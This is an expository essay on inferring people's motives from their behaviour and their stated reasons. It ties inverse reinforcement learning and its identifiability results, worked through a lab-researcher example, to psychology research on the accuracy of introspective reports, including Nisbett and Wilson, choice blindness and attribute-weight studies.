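# Using people's stated reasons to infer their motives

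## Why behaviour alone can leave motives undetermined

Preference learning is the study of methods for inferring what people want from data about them. Most of these methods start from choices, such as the route a driver takes or the product a customer buys, and a choice can leave open the motive behind it. A motive is a consideration that moves a person to act, and the test for one is how the action would change if that consideration went away. Anything people say about why they acted, whether in free text, ratings or answers to set questions, is a report. Reports are a kind of side information, which is data other than the observed behaviour that can narrow an inference about motives. Behaviour sometimes leaves nearly everything about a person's motives open, and how much a report could add depends on what is left open.

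Take a researcher who often stays late in a shared laboratory. Staying satisfies her curiosity about an experiment, gives her company and advances a project. Write $x_c$, $x_s$ and $x_g$ for how much curiosity, company and progress towards the goal an evening offers, and $w_c$, $w_s$ and $w_g$ for the motive weights, which measure how strongly each motive counts in her choices. Staying then has the utility

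$$U = w_c x_c + w_s x_s + w_g x_g - 1,$$

where the 1 is the cost of a late night and going home has a utility of zero. She does not always take the better option. Under logistic choice, a common assumption, she stays with probability $1/(1+e^{-U})$, which is one half when $U$ is 0 and climbs towards certainty as $U$ grows. An assumption of this sort, giving the probability of each action for given motives and a given situation, is a behaviour model.

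On an ordinary evening the laboratory offers all three things, so every $x$ is 1 and the utility of staying is the sum of the weights minus 1. Any weights that add up to 2 give a 73% chance of staying, so behaviour on these evenings can't distinguish between someone driven purely by curiosity, someone who comes only for the company and someone with mixed motives that include the deadline. Their chances of staying differ when the colleagues are away and $x_s$ drops to 0.

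| Weights (curiosity, company, goal) | Chance of staying, ordinary evening | Chance of staying, colleagues away |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 2, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 73% | 62% |

Observing more ordinary evenings does not reveal how much weight each motive has. After ten evenings, an observer has a rough idea of how often she stays. After ten thousand, the observer knows the 73% almost exactly and can work back to a sum of 2, but still cannot tell how that sum is split, because the weights affect the probability only through their total. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general point as a fact about the model, not about any particular method: if two sets of preferences lead to the same distribution of behaviour, no estimator that uses only that behaviour can distinguish them. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated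 assumptions fix it uniquely, so the split among her motives is not identified from ordinary evenings.

An evening without colleagues is a separating situation, one in which different motives lead to different actions. We can calculate $w_c + w_g$ from how often she stays on such evenings, and subtracting that from 2 gives $w_s$. A few evenings with the project on hold would then separate $w_c$ from $w_g$. The calculation is easy because the example fixes the downside of staying and the noisiness of her choices in advance, and because it removes company without changing anything else. In a real laboratory, the absence of colleagues also frees equipment and makes the room quieter, and $x_c$ may well change too.

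Someone predicting how many people will be in the building on the next ordinary Tuesday doesn't need to know their motives, but a department about to let half its staff work from home does, because the three researchers in the table would respond with staying rates of 73%, 27% and 62%. Economists have long worried about the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been very high for so long that the historical record has little variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. The study it describes estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to simulate other tax rates. A summary of past purchases would not have been enough to predict what buyers would do under those rates.

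### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In machine learning, the general problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and an algorithm searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, after the economists' work on sequences of choices had begun. Rawat and Rust survey both.

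Both fields describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a discount factor below 1, which gives less weight to later rewards. Both also use nearly the same choice rule, in which better actions are more likely but never certain. Economists derive it by assuming that the person responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers derive it by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, which is called entropy regularisation. The late evening is about the smallest possible example, with one decision, two actions and no future to consider.

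The method can be useful without identifying anyone's motives. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that its route recommendations improved by 16–24%. Recommending a route only requires ranking routes correctly, which is possible whether a cyclist avoids a hill out of laziness or fear.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an agent's reward is hard to infer from its behaviour. An agent that always acts optimally will behave identically in every environment whether its rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because these are the same preferences written on different scales. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so no observation can contradict it. Amin and Singh call both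 cases representational and don't consider them much of a loss. Experimental unidentifiability, as they call it, is more serious. It occurs when two rewards differ in substance and would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. The three researchers in the table are an example of this.

How large is the remaining ambiguity? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked it out exactly for agents with the softened choice rule. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the observed probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $\lambda$ the noisiness of choice, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$. Then for any function $v$ whatever over the states, the reward

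$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

leads to precisely the observed behaviour. The function $v$ is the value of being in each state, counting everything that is likely to follow, and the behaviour puts no restriction on it. Counting makes this plausible. With ten states and three actions there are thirty rewards to find, but only twenty independent probabilities to observe, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten numbers are left free, one for each state.

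The freedom amounts to moving value between the present and the future. If the researcher stays late, she may enjoy the hour itself, or she may want to find a finished result in the morning. A single policy in a single environment is consistent with either explanation. This ambiguity differs somewhat from the one in the late-evening example, where three motives always occur together.

### What a change of environment recovers

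Observing behaviour in different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. For example, someone who cares very little about tomorrow and still stays late is probably not doing it for the morning's result. Each policy alone leaves its value function undetermined, but the same reward must fit both policies, which constrains the two value functions jointly. If the environments differ enough, these constraints leave only the constant undetermined.

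The theorem assumes that the two agents, or one agent on two occasions, have exactly the same reward and follow the softened choice rule optimally. It also assumes that the observer knows the policies, transition probabilities, discount factors and noise level. Long observation can supply the policies and transition probabilities if the agent keeps returning to every state, but the discount factors and noise level have to come from elsewhere. If the assumptions are wrong, the equations may have no solution, in which case the observer at least learns that something is wrong. Even when a unique solution exists, small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are only slightly different.

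The original definition of "sufficiently different" is hard to check, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. Under this condition, two discount factors in one environment are enough only if the available actions lead to sufficiently different next states. If the environment contains something that evolves regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, then observing more agents never recovers the full reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, like the late-evening utility, the paper also requires the features to be linearly independent. On ordinary evenings this requirement fails, because curiosity, company and progress are all 1 if she stays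 and all 0 if she leaves.

What an observer can infer also depends on which environments they see. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. Feedback from the first recovers a reward that works in both, but feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Even unlimited feedback from a poorly chosen environment may not help. Amin and Singh reach a more optimistic result by giving the observer more power. If an experimenter can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments is enough to remove all the experimental ambiguity for an optimal agent. A psychologist can have this kind of control over a mouse in a maze, but few people have it over a colleague's working life.

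For social motives, it is natural to vary whom a person is with. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. A negative level means the agent wants the others to do badly. An observer who sees only one group cannot separate an agent's intrinsic reward from the altruistic part, even if the altruism levels are known. If each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, the observer can infer the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, and not knowing the altruism levels adds no further ambiguity. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everybody. The second assumption would be strange in the laboratory, where she may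 stay late for one colleague and leave early to avoid another.

Predicting what someone will do often doesn't require recovering their motives completely. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits two observed agents yields optimal behaviour in a third environment, even though the reward is not unique. Rawat and Rust point to economic work in which some predictions about new policies hold despite the ambiguity. If the researcher's colleagues will always be there, we don't need to know how much weight she puts on company. The ambiguity matters when we predict behaviour in situations where the possible motives would lead to different choices, and the data contain no such situation.

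### When the decision procedure is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the researcher turns her preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which makes motives much harder to infer. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure, biases included, that converts the reward into a policy. Observation at best reveals the policy $p(R)$. Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces the policy from the reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed policy.

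In the laboratory example, that planner would be pure habit. The researcher would stay on 73% of evenings with colleagues and 27% without them, whatever she wanted. Alternatively, suppose she dislikes company, with a weight of −2, gains 1 from a late night instead of losing it, and leans towards whichever option she likes less. Her chance of staying is again 73% when colleagues are in and 27% when they are away, the same as for the woman who comes only for the company. The evenings that separated the three sets of weights can't rule out this combination of reversed weights and reversed planner, because it predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Amin and Singh's method of choosing environments worked only because the method assumed an optimal agent.

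Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts does not help to rule out these ones, however silly they seem. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The habit account, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, needs little beyond the policy itself, so it is among the simplest. Turning a pair $(p, R)$ into its reverse $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs, so a person's preferences and their exact opposite are about equally complex. Both results depend on the programming language being a reasonable one, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable" here. The paper also conjectures, with qualitative arguments, that the account people would actually endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. This is plausible, because such an account would have to include, for example, why an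 irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People do infer one another's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any method for inferring preferences has to include some. Logistic choice with a positive noise level is one such assumption, and it rules out the perverse researcher.

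Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that building a completely accurate model of how motives produce behaviour would amount to solving much of psychology, so every usable model is wrong to some degree. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong one led to smaller errors. This is a good reason not to conclude from the impossibility result that inferring motives is hopeless, though an observer who sees only the behaviour may have trouble telling how wrong the model is.

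We could also ask people what their motives are. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea, using people's own assessments of how rational they are, but reject the simple version because these assessments vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer. This is a reason not to treat a person's word as the truth about her, but an unreliable answer can still be evidence, provided we know something about how people come to give it.

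### The report as a second channel

Probability theory has a standard way to combine two imperfect sources. Let $b$ be the observed behaviour, $r$ the report and $w$ the motive weights. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(w \mid b, r) \propto P(w)\cdot P(b \mid w)\cdot P(r \mid w, b).$$

The left-hand side is the probability of each set of weights given the behaviour and the report, and the sign $\propto$ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. $P(w)$ is the probability of each set of weights beforehand. $P(b \mid w)$ is the behaviour model, the probability that a person with those weights would do what she did. $P(r \mid w, b)$ is the reporting model, the assumed probability that a person with those weights who had acted that way would answer as she did when asked the question in that particular form. The behaviour appears in this last factor because people explain what they have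 done, and may tailor the explanation to it.

Suppose the three sets of weights in the table are the only candidates and are equally probable at the start. They remain equally probable after any number of ordinary evenings, and the best prediction for an evening without colleagues is the average of the three rates, 54%. Then the researcher says that she stays for the company. If someone moved purely by curiosity would say this 20% of the time, someone moved purely by company 60%, and someone moved by both 30%, the probabilities of the three become 18%, 55% and 27%, and the prediction falls to 45%.

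The answer changed the probabilities only because of the three percentages assigned to it, which are invented. If everyone in the laboratory gives that answer 40% of the time because it sounds friendly, whatever their motive, the probabilities stay at one third each and the answer provides no evidence about motive. If people who come for the company are embarrassed about it and mention it less than others do, the same answer is evidence against company as a motive. Watching ordinary evenings cannot show which of these reporting models is right. Even a sincere answer can be wrong, because people sometimes confabulate, which means they sincerely give a reason that did not produce the action.

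Robot designers face the same problem. *Masked IRL* (2025) adds language to demonstrations because many rewards can explain one demonstration, and finds neither source sufficient alone. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula with the same three factors to a driver who nudges the steering wheel near a construction zone and says "Stay away from the cones!" The nudge might have been about the cones, a lane change or a puddle, and the words help show which. To use the words, the system needs to know how probable they are, given the driver's preferences and the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues judge it infeasible to model directly how people produce free-form sentences, so they have a language model estimate the change in preferences the driver meant to convey, along with a confidence score, and treat the estimate as a noisy measurement of the real change. In their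 simulations, this cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with the baselines, one of which used the physical corrections alone.

The driver, though, is telling the car what to do next, while the researcher is explaining why she did something, and she may not know why. Interpreting her answers also requires a reporting model, which could come from an assumption, a language model's guess, or studies of people whose motives an experimenter has established by other means. It is less clear whether the model can be learned from the same evenings and answers it is supposed to interpret, because different motives could produce the same words under different reporting models, much as different preferences can produce the same actions under different planners.

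## How accurately people report why they acted

When the researcher says she stays late for the company, she may be describing what she hopes to get from the evening or explaining what caused her to stay. She can be right about one and wrong about the other. Most of the well-known experiments on people's explanations test whether people can name what caused a choice, so they give only indirect evidence about how accurately people report their aims.

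### Aims and causes

Suppose an employee has a deadline and also likes her colleagues. Both give her a reason to stay at work, but she may stay only because of the deadline. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts differs from her other reasons in that it causes the action. Likewise, a motive must have caused what she did as well as counted in favour of doing it.

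People's actions have many causes that they don't consider when deciding what to do. A researcher with a cold flat may stay at the bench because the laboratory is warm, without ever thinking of the warmth as a reason. Her account of what made her stay is then incomplete, though she may be right about what she was staying for. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, argues that much of the psychological literature on confabulation confuses the reasons for which people act with other things that move them. He holds that people can often correctly report which considerations they acted on, while remaining largely unaware of why those considerations strike them as reasons. He concludes that psychologists have misread what the experiments reveal, not that the experiments are invalid.

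In preference learning, a stated reason that gives the wrong aim is a bigger problem than one that omits a cause, because the wrong aim directly distorts the estimated motive weights. Omitting a cause, such as the warmth, does harm mainly when the behaviour model omits it too. The model will then attribute the extra evenings to whichever consideration happens to be stronger on cold nights.

### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

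*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against relying on people's explanations of their own behavior. In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone said no.

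The shoppers were trying to pick the best pair of stockings, as the interviewers had asked, not the pair on the right. Nothing in the results suggests that they were wrong about that aim. They were wrong about what had influenced their judgement, since identical pairs could not have differed in knit or weave. A preference-learning method would need to include the position effect to model their choices, but it would be a mistake to infer that shoppers value the right-hand side of a table.

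In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were chosen to prompt a particular answer later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, would be more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the intended answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had, but these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than had probably been influenced.

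A third study bears more directly on motives. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students then said that the irritating traits had made them like him less. According to Nisbett and Wilson, they had cause and effect reversed, because their dislike of him made the traits irritating. The students therefore overlooked a background cause and also credited his traits with an influence they did not have.

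Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own actions and feelings by consulting theories, mostly shared with others in their culture, about what usually causes what. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that none of her enemies had come. Her answer will be right if the theory happens to fit her case.

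Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials and had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who read no file, estimated how such facts would affect their opinion of someone.

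| Judgement | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' estimates | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but so did the observers, whose estimates correlated 0.98 with the actual effects (1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation). Both groups did badly at describing the influences on the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This comparison is the observer test. Later versions make the test harder by letting the observer see the person's choices, which these observers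 did not see.

If reports came entirely from shared theories, they would be useless for telling one person's motives from another's. The researcher who works late out of curiosity and the one who does so for company would both give whatever explanation their culture supplies, and the reporting model would assign it the same probability in both cases. Nisbett and Wilson don't make that claim about all reports. They make an exception, important for anyone interested in aims, for things a person may know that no observer does, including whether she was pursuing a particular intention. They allow that this knowledge sometimes makes her explanation the better one, and they classify it as knowledge of mental content rather than of the process that leads from a stimulus to a response.

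### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. They acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a stimulus may have been necessary for a response without being its main cause. A student who says she named Tide because her mother uses it could be right about the more important cause, even if she would have named another brand without the word pair.

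Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several experiments relied on unsuitable statistical tests. Their reanalysis of the job-applicant study found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table are based on very little data, since each compares averages for just five facts.

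Averages can also hide the information that preference learning needs. If everyone overstated the effect of good credentials by the same amount, the average report would be wrong, but the differences between reports would still show who cares more about credentials. The experiment couldn't test this, because each participant read only one version of the file. If a participant read the version with the spilled coffee, nobody observed how she would have rated the person without it, so the coffee's effect on her liking is unknown.

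Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test because of demand characteristics, the cues from which people in an experiment work out what the experimenter expects. If both groups answer in line with these expectations, they will agree whether or not the participants can observe their own thinking. The result for intelligence points to another problem with the test. When a shared theory is correct, people who can observe their own thinking will give the same answers as people who can't.

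Peter White, who joined the debate in 1980 and reviewed it in 1988, treated introspective access and the accuracy of causal reports as separate topics. A person might report an influence correctly because she inferred it, or incorrectly because she had forgotten it by the time someone asked. Preference learning doesn't need to settle whether people have introspective access, as long as their reports vary measurably with their motives.

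*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. A shopper may be aware of looking along the table, comparing the pairs of stockings and settling on one. Nisbett and Wilson guess that shoppers favoured the right-hand side because a habit of shopping around made them hold off from choosing the first pairs they saw. A shopper could notice herself holding off without realising that this favoured the pairs on the right. But the objection defends introspection by narrowing what it covers, and it doesn't show that shoppers were right to explain their choice by the quality of the stockings.

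### Choice blindness

In the stocking study, people knew which pair they had chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson and his colleagues tested whether people would notice if their choice was switched. They showed participants two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants objected to only 13% of the swaps and otherwise explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

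In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) found very few differences between the words people used to explain their real choices and those they used to explain swapped ones. They compared word frequencies and used latent semantic analysis, which measures how similar texts are from the patterns of words in them.

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. Participants pointed out 27 of 160 swaps (17%), and only 12 people pointed out any. Another 12 mentioned the swaps when a questionnaire asked about problems with the task. Once told that there was a group with swaps, 26 of the 32 correctly said they were in it. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later answers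 may have been guesses, but the number of people who report the swaps clearly depends on how and when the experimenter asks.

People can fail to notice when their political answers are reversed, just as they can when their choice of a face is swapped. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had magicians question 56 people in Buenos Aires about 12 political statements and secretly reverse some of the answers. When asked to justify 131 reversed answers, people noticed something wrong with 40% of them, and when they did, they always assumed the mistake was their own. They noticed more often when they had felt strongly about the statement. An earlier experiment in Sweden had shifted people's voting intentions, but in Buenos Aires nobody who favored a candidate switched to the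 other one.

An online version with thousands of participants gave similar results. People let 55% of 4,848 altered answers stand, and their voting intentions changed only slightly more often than those of a control group (5% against 3.9%). They also expressed less confidence in the altered answers, even those they let stand. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the alterations always moved an answer to just across the midpoint of the scale, so a firm supporter of a statement was shown an answer that mildly opposed it. Her lower confidence could equally reflect a conscious doubt that she didn't bother to act on.

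Many people who seem blind to a swap may notice it but not mention it. Grassi and colleagues tested this by asking 41 people to choose between photographs on a screen, then replacing the chosen photograph with the other one 8 times per person. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people had not mentioned any swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

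Jefferson's definition also requires confabulation to be sincere, so a participant who knows that she chose the other photograph and plays along isn't confabulating. Her made-up reasons are weak evidence of how well people know their real ones.

The evidence that people notice swaps without saying so is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white portraits and later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils still widened at swapped portraits, including those they neither mentioned nor picked out afterwards. Grassi and colleagues think this indicates that people had noticed. A similar result in an earlier eye-tracking study was attributed to mental effort without awareness. The memory test helps rule out that explanation for the photographs, but less convincingly for the portraits. Participants in both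 experiments also spoke up far more often than the 13% reported in 2005, and neither experiment used sleight of hand. Grassi and colleagues expect that people in the original kind of experiment also noticed swaps and kept quiet, perhaps because they were reluctant to accuse the experimenter, but they did not test this.

### What a swap shows about ordinary explanations

Even if many participants played along, some probably did not notice that the photographs had been swapped, and their explanations are real confabulations. They gave reasons for choosing a woman they had not chosen, so those reasons cannot have produced the choice. People can therefore explain a choice fluently and sincerely without drawing on its actual cause, and an interviewer can't tell from an explanation's fluency that it is accurate.

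Johansson's group went further and argued, as Taya and colleagues describe it, that people may also confabulate explanations of their real choices, because these hardly differ in content from explanations given after a swap. This doesn't follow. Someone who likes a warm smile may choose a woman for her smile and then, when handed the other photograph, praise that woman's smile too. "She has a nice smile" explains the choice when said of the woman they chose, but not when said of the other woman. In both cases, the person is right about what they look for in a face.

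People's explanations of real and swapped choices can use the same words but differ in how much they tell us about motives. Suppose half of a group choose faces for the smile and half for the hair. When they explain their real choices, 60% of the first half and 30% of the second mention the smile, which makes 45% overall. When the faces are swapped and they explain a choice they did not make, 45% of each half mention the smile. The overall rate is the same, but mentioning the smile is evidence of a person's motive only after a real choice, when it is twice as likely from someone who chose for the smile. To build a reporting model, we would have to compare people who made ordinary choices for different reasons, and choice blindness experiments do not sort people this way.

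The swaps also involve choices that many people barely cared about. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, participants were more likely to speak up about a swap when they had been confident of their choice. Some said the two pictures were so similar that they had picked almost at random, so there may have been little reason behind the choice for them to report. A decision to spend evening after evening in a laboratory is probably less arbitrary, although people may do that out of habit rather than for a reason.

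### Reports of attribute weights

To measure how accurate ordinary reports are, an experimenter has to find out what influenced each person's choices without relying on what the person says. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) did this by having each participant make 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards participants rated how much each attribute had mattered. They did not know this question was coming, but the instructions had told them to pay attention to how they chose.

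The analysis resembles the model of the late evenings. Each option has a value

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9,$$

where the $x$s describe its attributes and the $w$s are the person's weights on them. She chooses option A over option B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)})$, where a larger $\beta$ means less noisy choices. Because the attributes varied from one choice to the next, 100 choices were enough to estimate the weights. The researchers also considered shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or giving every attribute that counts the same weight. Only 40% of participants used the full weighting with no shortcuts. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, and so probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices.

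For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine weights fitted to her choices.

| Choices | Participants | Mean correlation | Mean correlation without people who used one attribute | Identified their whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
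| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

In the studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score a perfect correlation. Excluding them lowers the averages only slightly. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between a third and a half identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

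These figures alone would not have convinced Nisbett and Wilson. They knew of studies where stockbrokers and clinical psychologists described, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave different factors, but replied that these people were only repeating rules they had learned in training. They proposed comparing a stockbroker's account of her own weights with her account of her neighbour's weights. Morris and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison in two further studies. They paired each of about 420 observers with an earlier participant and showed the observer all 100 of that person's choices. The observers then answered the same questions about the person, with a cash bonus for accuracy that the original participants had not received.

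The original participants still did better than the observers. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. If people explained themselves just as an outsider would, there should have been no difference. The observers' scores also show that part of the participants' accuracy could come from watching themselves choose, without any introspection.

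Besides introspection, the remaining advantage could have come from participants' memories of earlier choices between real homes, or from theories about their own tastes that no observer shared. Morris and colleagues think these sources probably don't explain all of it, because people with experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person demographically. They accept that neither finding rules this out. A preference-learning method could use the extra information whatever its source, but the information was unnecessary in this experiment because the choices alone were enough to estimate the weights.

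The accuracy surprised specialists. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists forecast an average correlation of 0.44 for the studies of homes. The highest forecast was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, averaging 0.32. The same people forecast almost exactly how many participants would identify their own method. The profession seems to have assumed that the failures of the 1970s applied to a kind of choice that people know quite a lot about.

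Individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is noise, since nine attributes are few for a correlation, but differences in choice method, understanding of the questions and model fit accounted for at most about a quarter of it. Morris and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from reasoning ability, attention and questionnaires about self-insight, but none of these predicted it reliably. We therefore can't judge from the average of 0.80 how far to trust a particular person's report, and asking how well she knows herself won't help much.

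An undergraduate thesis, Farber's *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), found a contrary result. Farber had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes and then rank the attributes. The top-ranked attribute matched the one suggested by their choices for only 12.9% of people, where guessing would give 11.1%. The sample is respectable, but 27 choices are probably too few to estimate one person's weights accurately. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed the 100 choices they used, and Farber could not assign 53.8% of participants to any systematic strategy. A mismatch may therefore come from an error in the estimate as easily as from an error in the person's report. Matching the top attribute is also a stricter standard than a correlation over all nine, because someone who weights two attributes almost equally can fail by ranking them in the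 wrong order. The thesis is only weak evidence that people understand their food choices less well than their choices of homes, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with food and more choices.

The larger study's conditions also made accurate reporting easier. Participants saw every relevant attribute labelled in a table and answered questions about those same attributes soon afterwards. Morris and colleagues point out that influences may be harder to notice when they are not stated explicitly, and that in social choices people may not want to recognise or admit what influences them.

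### From weights to motives

Suppose a woman choosing a home correctly reports that size mattered most. She may want room for friends to stay, a study where she can work undisturbed, or a place that will impress her parents. Any of these motives could give size the same weight in all 100 choices. The weight on an attribute measures how much that property of the home affects her choice, while her motive is the consideration that makes the property worth having. Morris and colleagues varied the homes but not the purposes people had for them. To find her motive, we would have to see what happens when a purpose goes away, for instance whether size still matters as much to her once her friends have moved to another city.

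In the laboratory example too, an evening with colleagues offers more company, and the researcher may know very well that company matters a lot to her. Even if she reported this correctly, it wouldn't show why she wants company. She could be lonely, hope her colleagues will think well of her, or be curious about the experiments they discuss. What she would do if the colleagues stayed but stopped talking about their work depends on which of these motives she has.

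People may know their aims better than they know how much weight they gave each attribute. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person can know which intention she was pursuing, and Sandis holds that people often identify the considerations they acted on. But people may also want to defend their aims. Jefferson treats self-explanation as the central element of confabulation and self-justification as the central element of rationalisation, and one answer can serve both purposes. The researcher's answer, "I wanted to see how the experiment came out", explains her late night and also makes her look good. To check such an answer, an experimenter needs some control over the aim, such as a way to make people curious or to remove what they were curious about.

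## Reports of curiosity, social motives and goals

### Curiosity in a free period

People who are paid to solve puzzles while an experimenter watches may be working for the money, to look clever or because they want to solve the puzzles. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci tried to isolate the last of these motives. After his participants had spent some time building shapes from plastic blocks, he told them he would be away for a few minutes and they could do as they liked. He left magazines within reach, and someone behind a one-way mirror timed how long each participant went on with the blocks.

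Psychologists call this the free-choice measure of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Intrinsic motivation includes curiosity, but people can also enjoy fitting blocks together without wanting to find anything out. The free period is a separating situation because it offers no money and no visible audience, so anyone who was working only for those should pick up a magazine.

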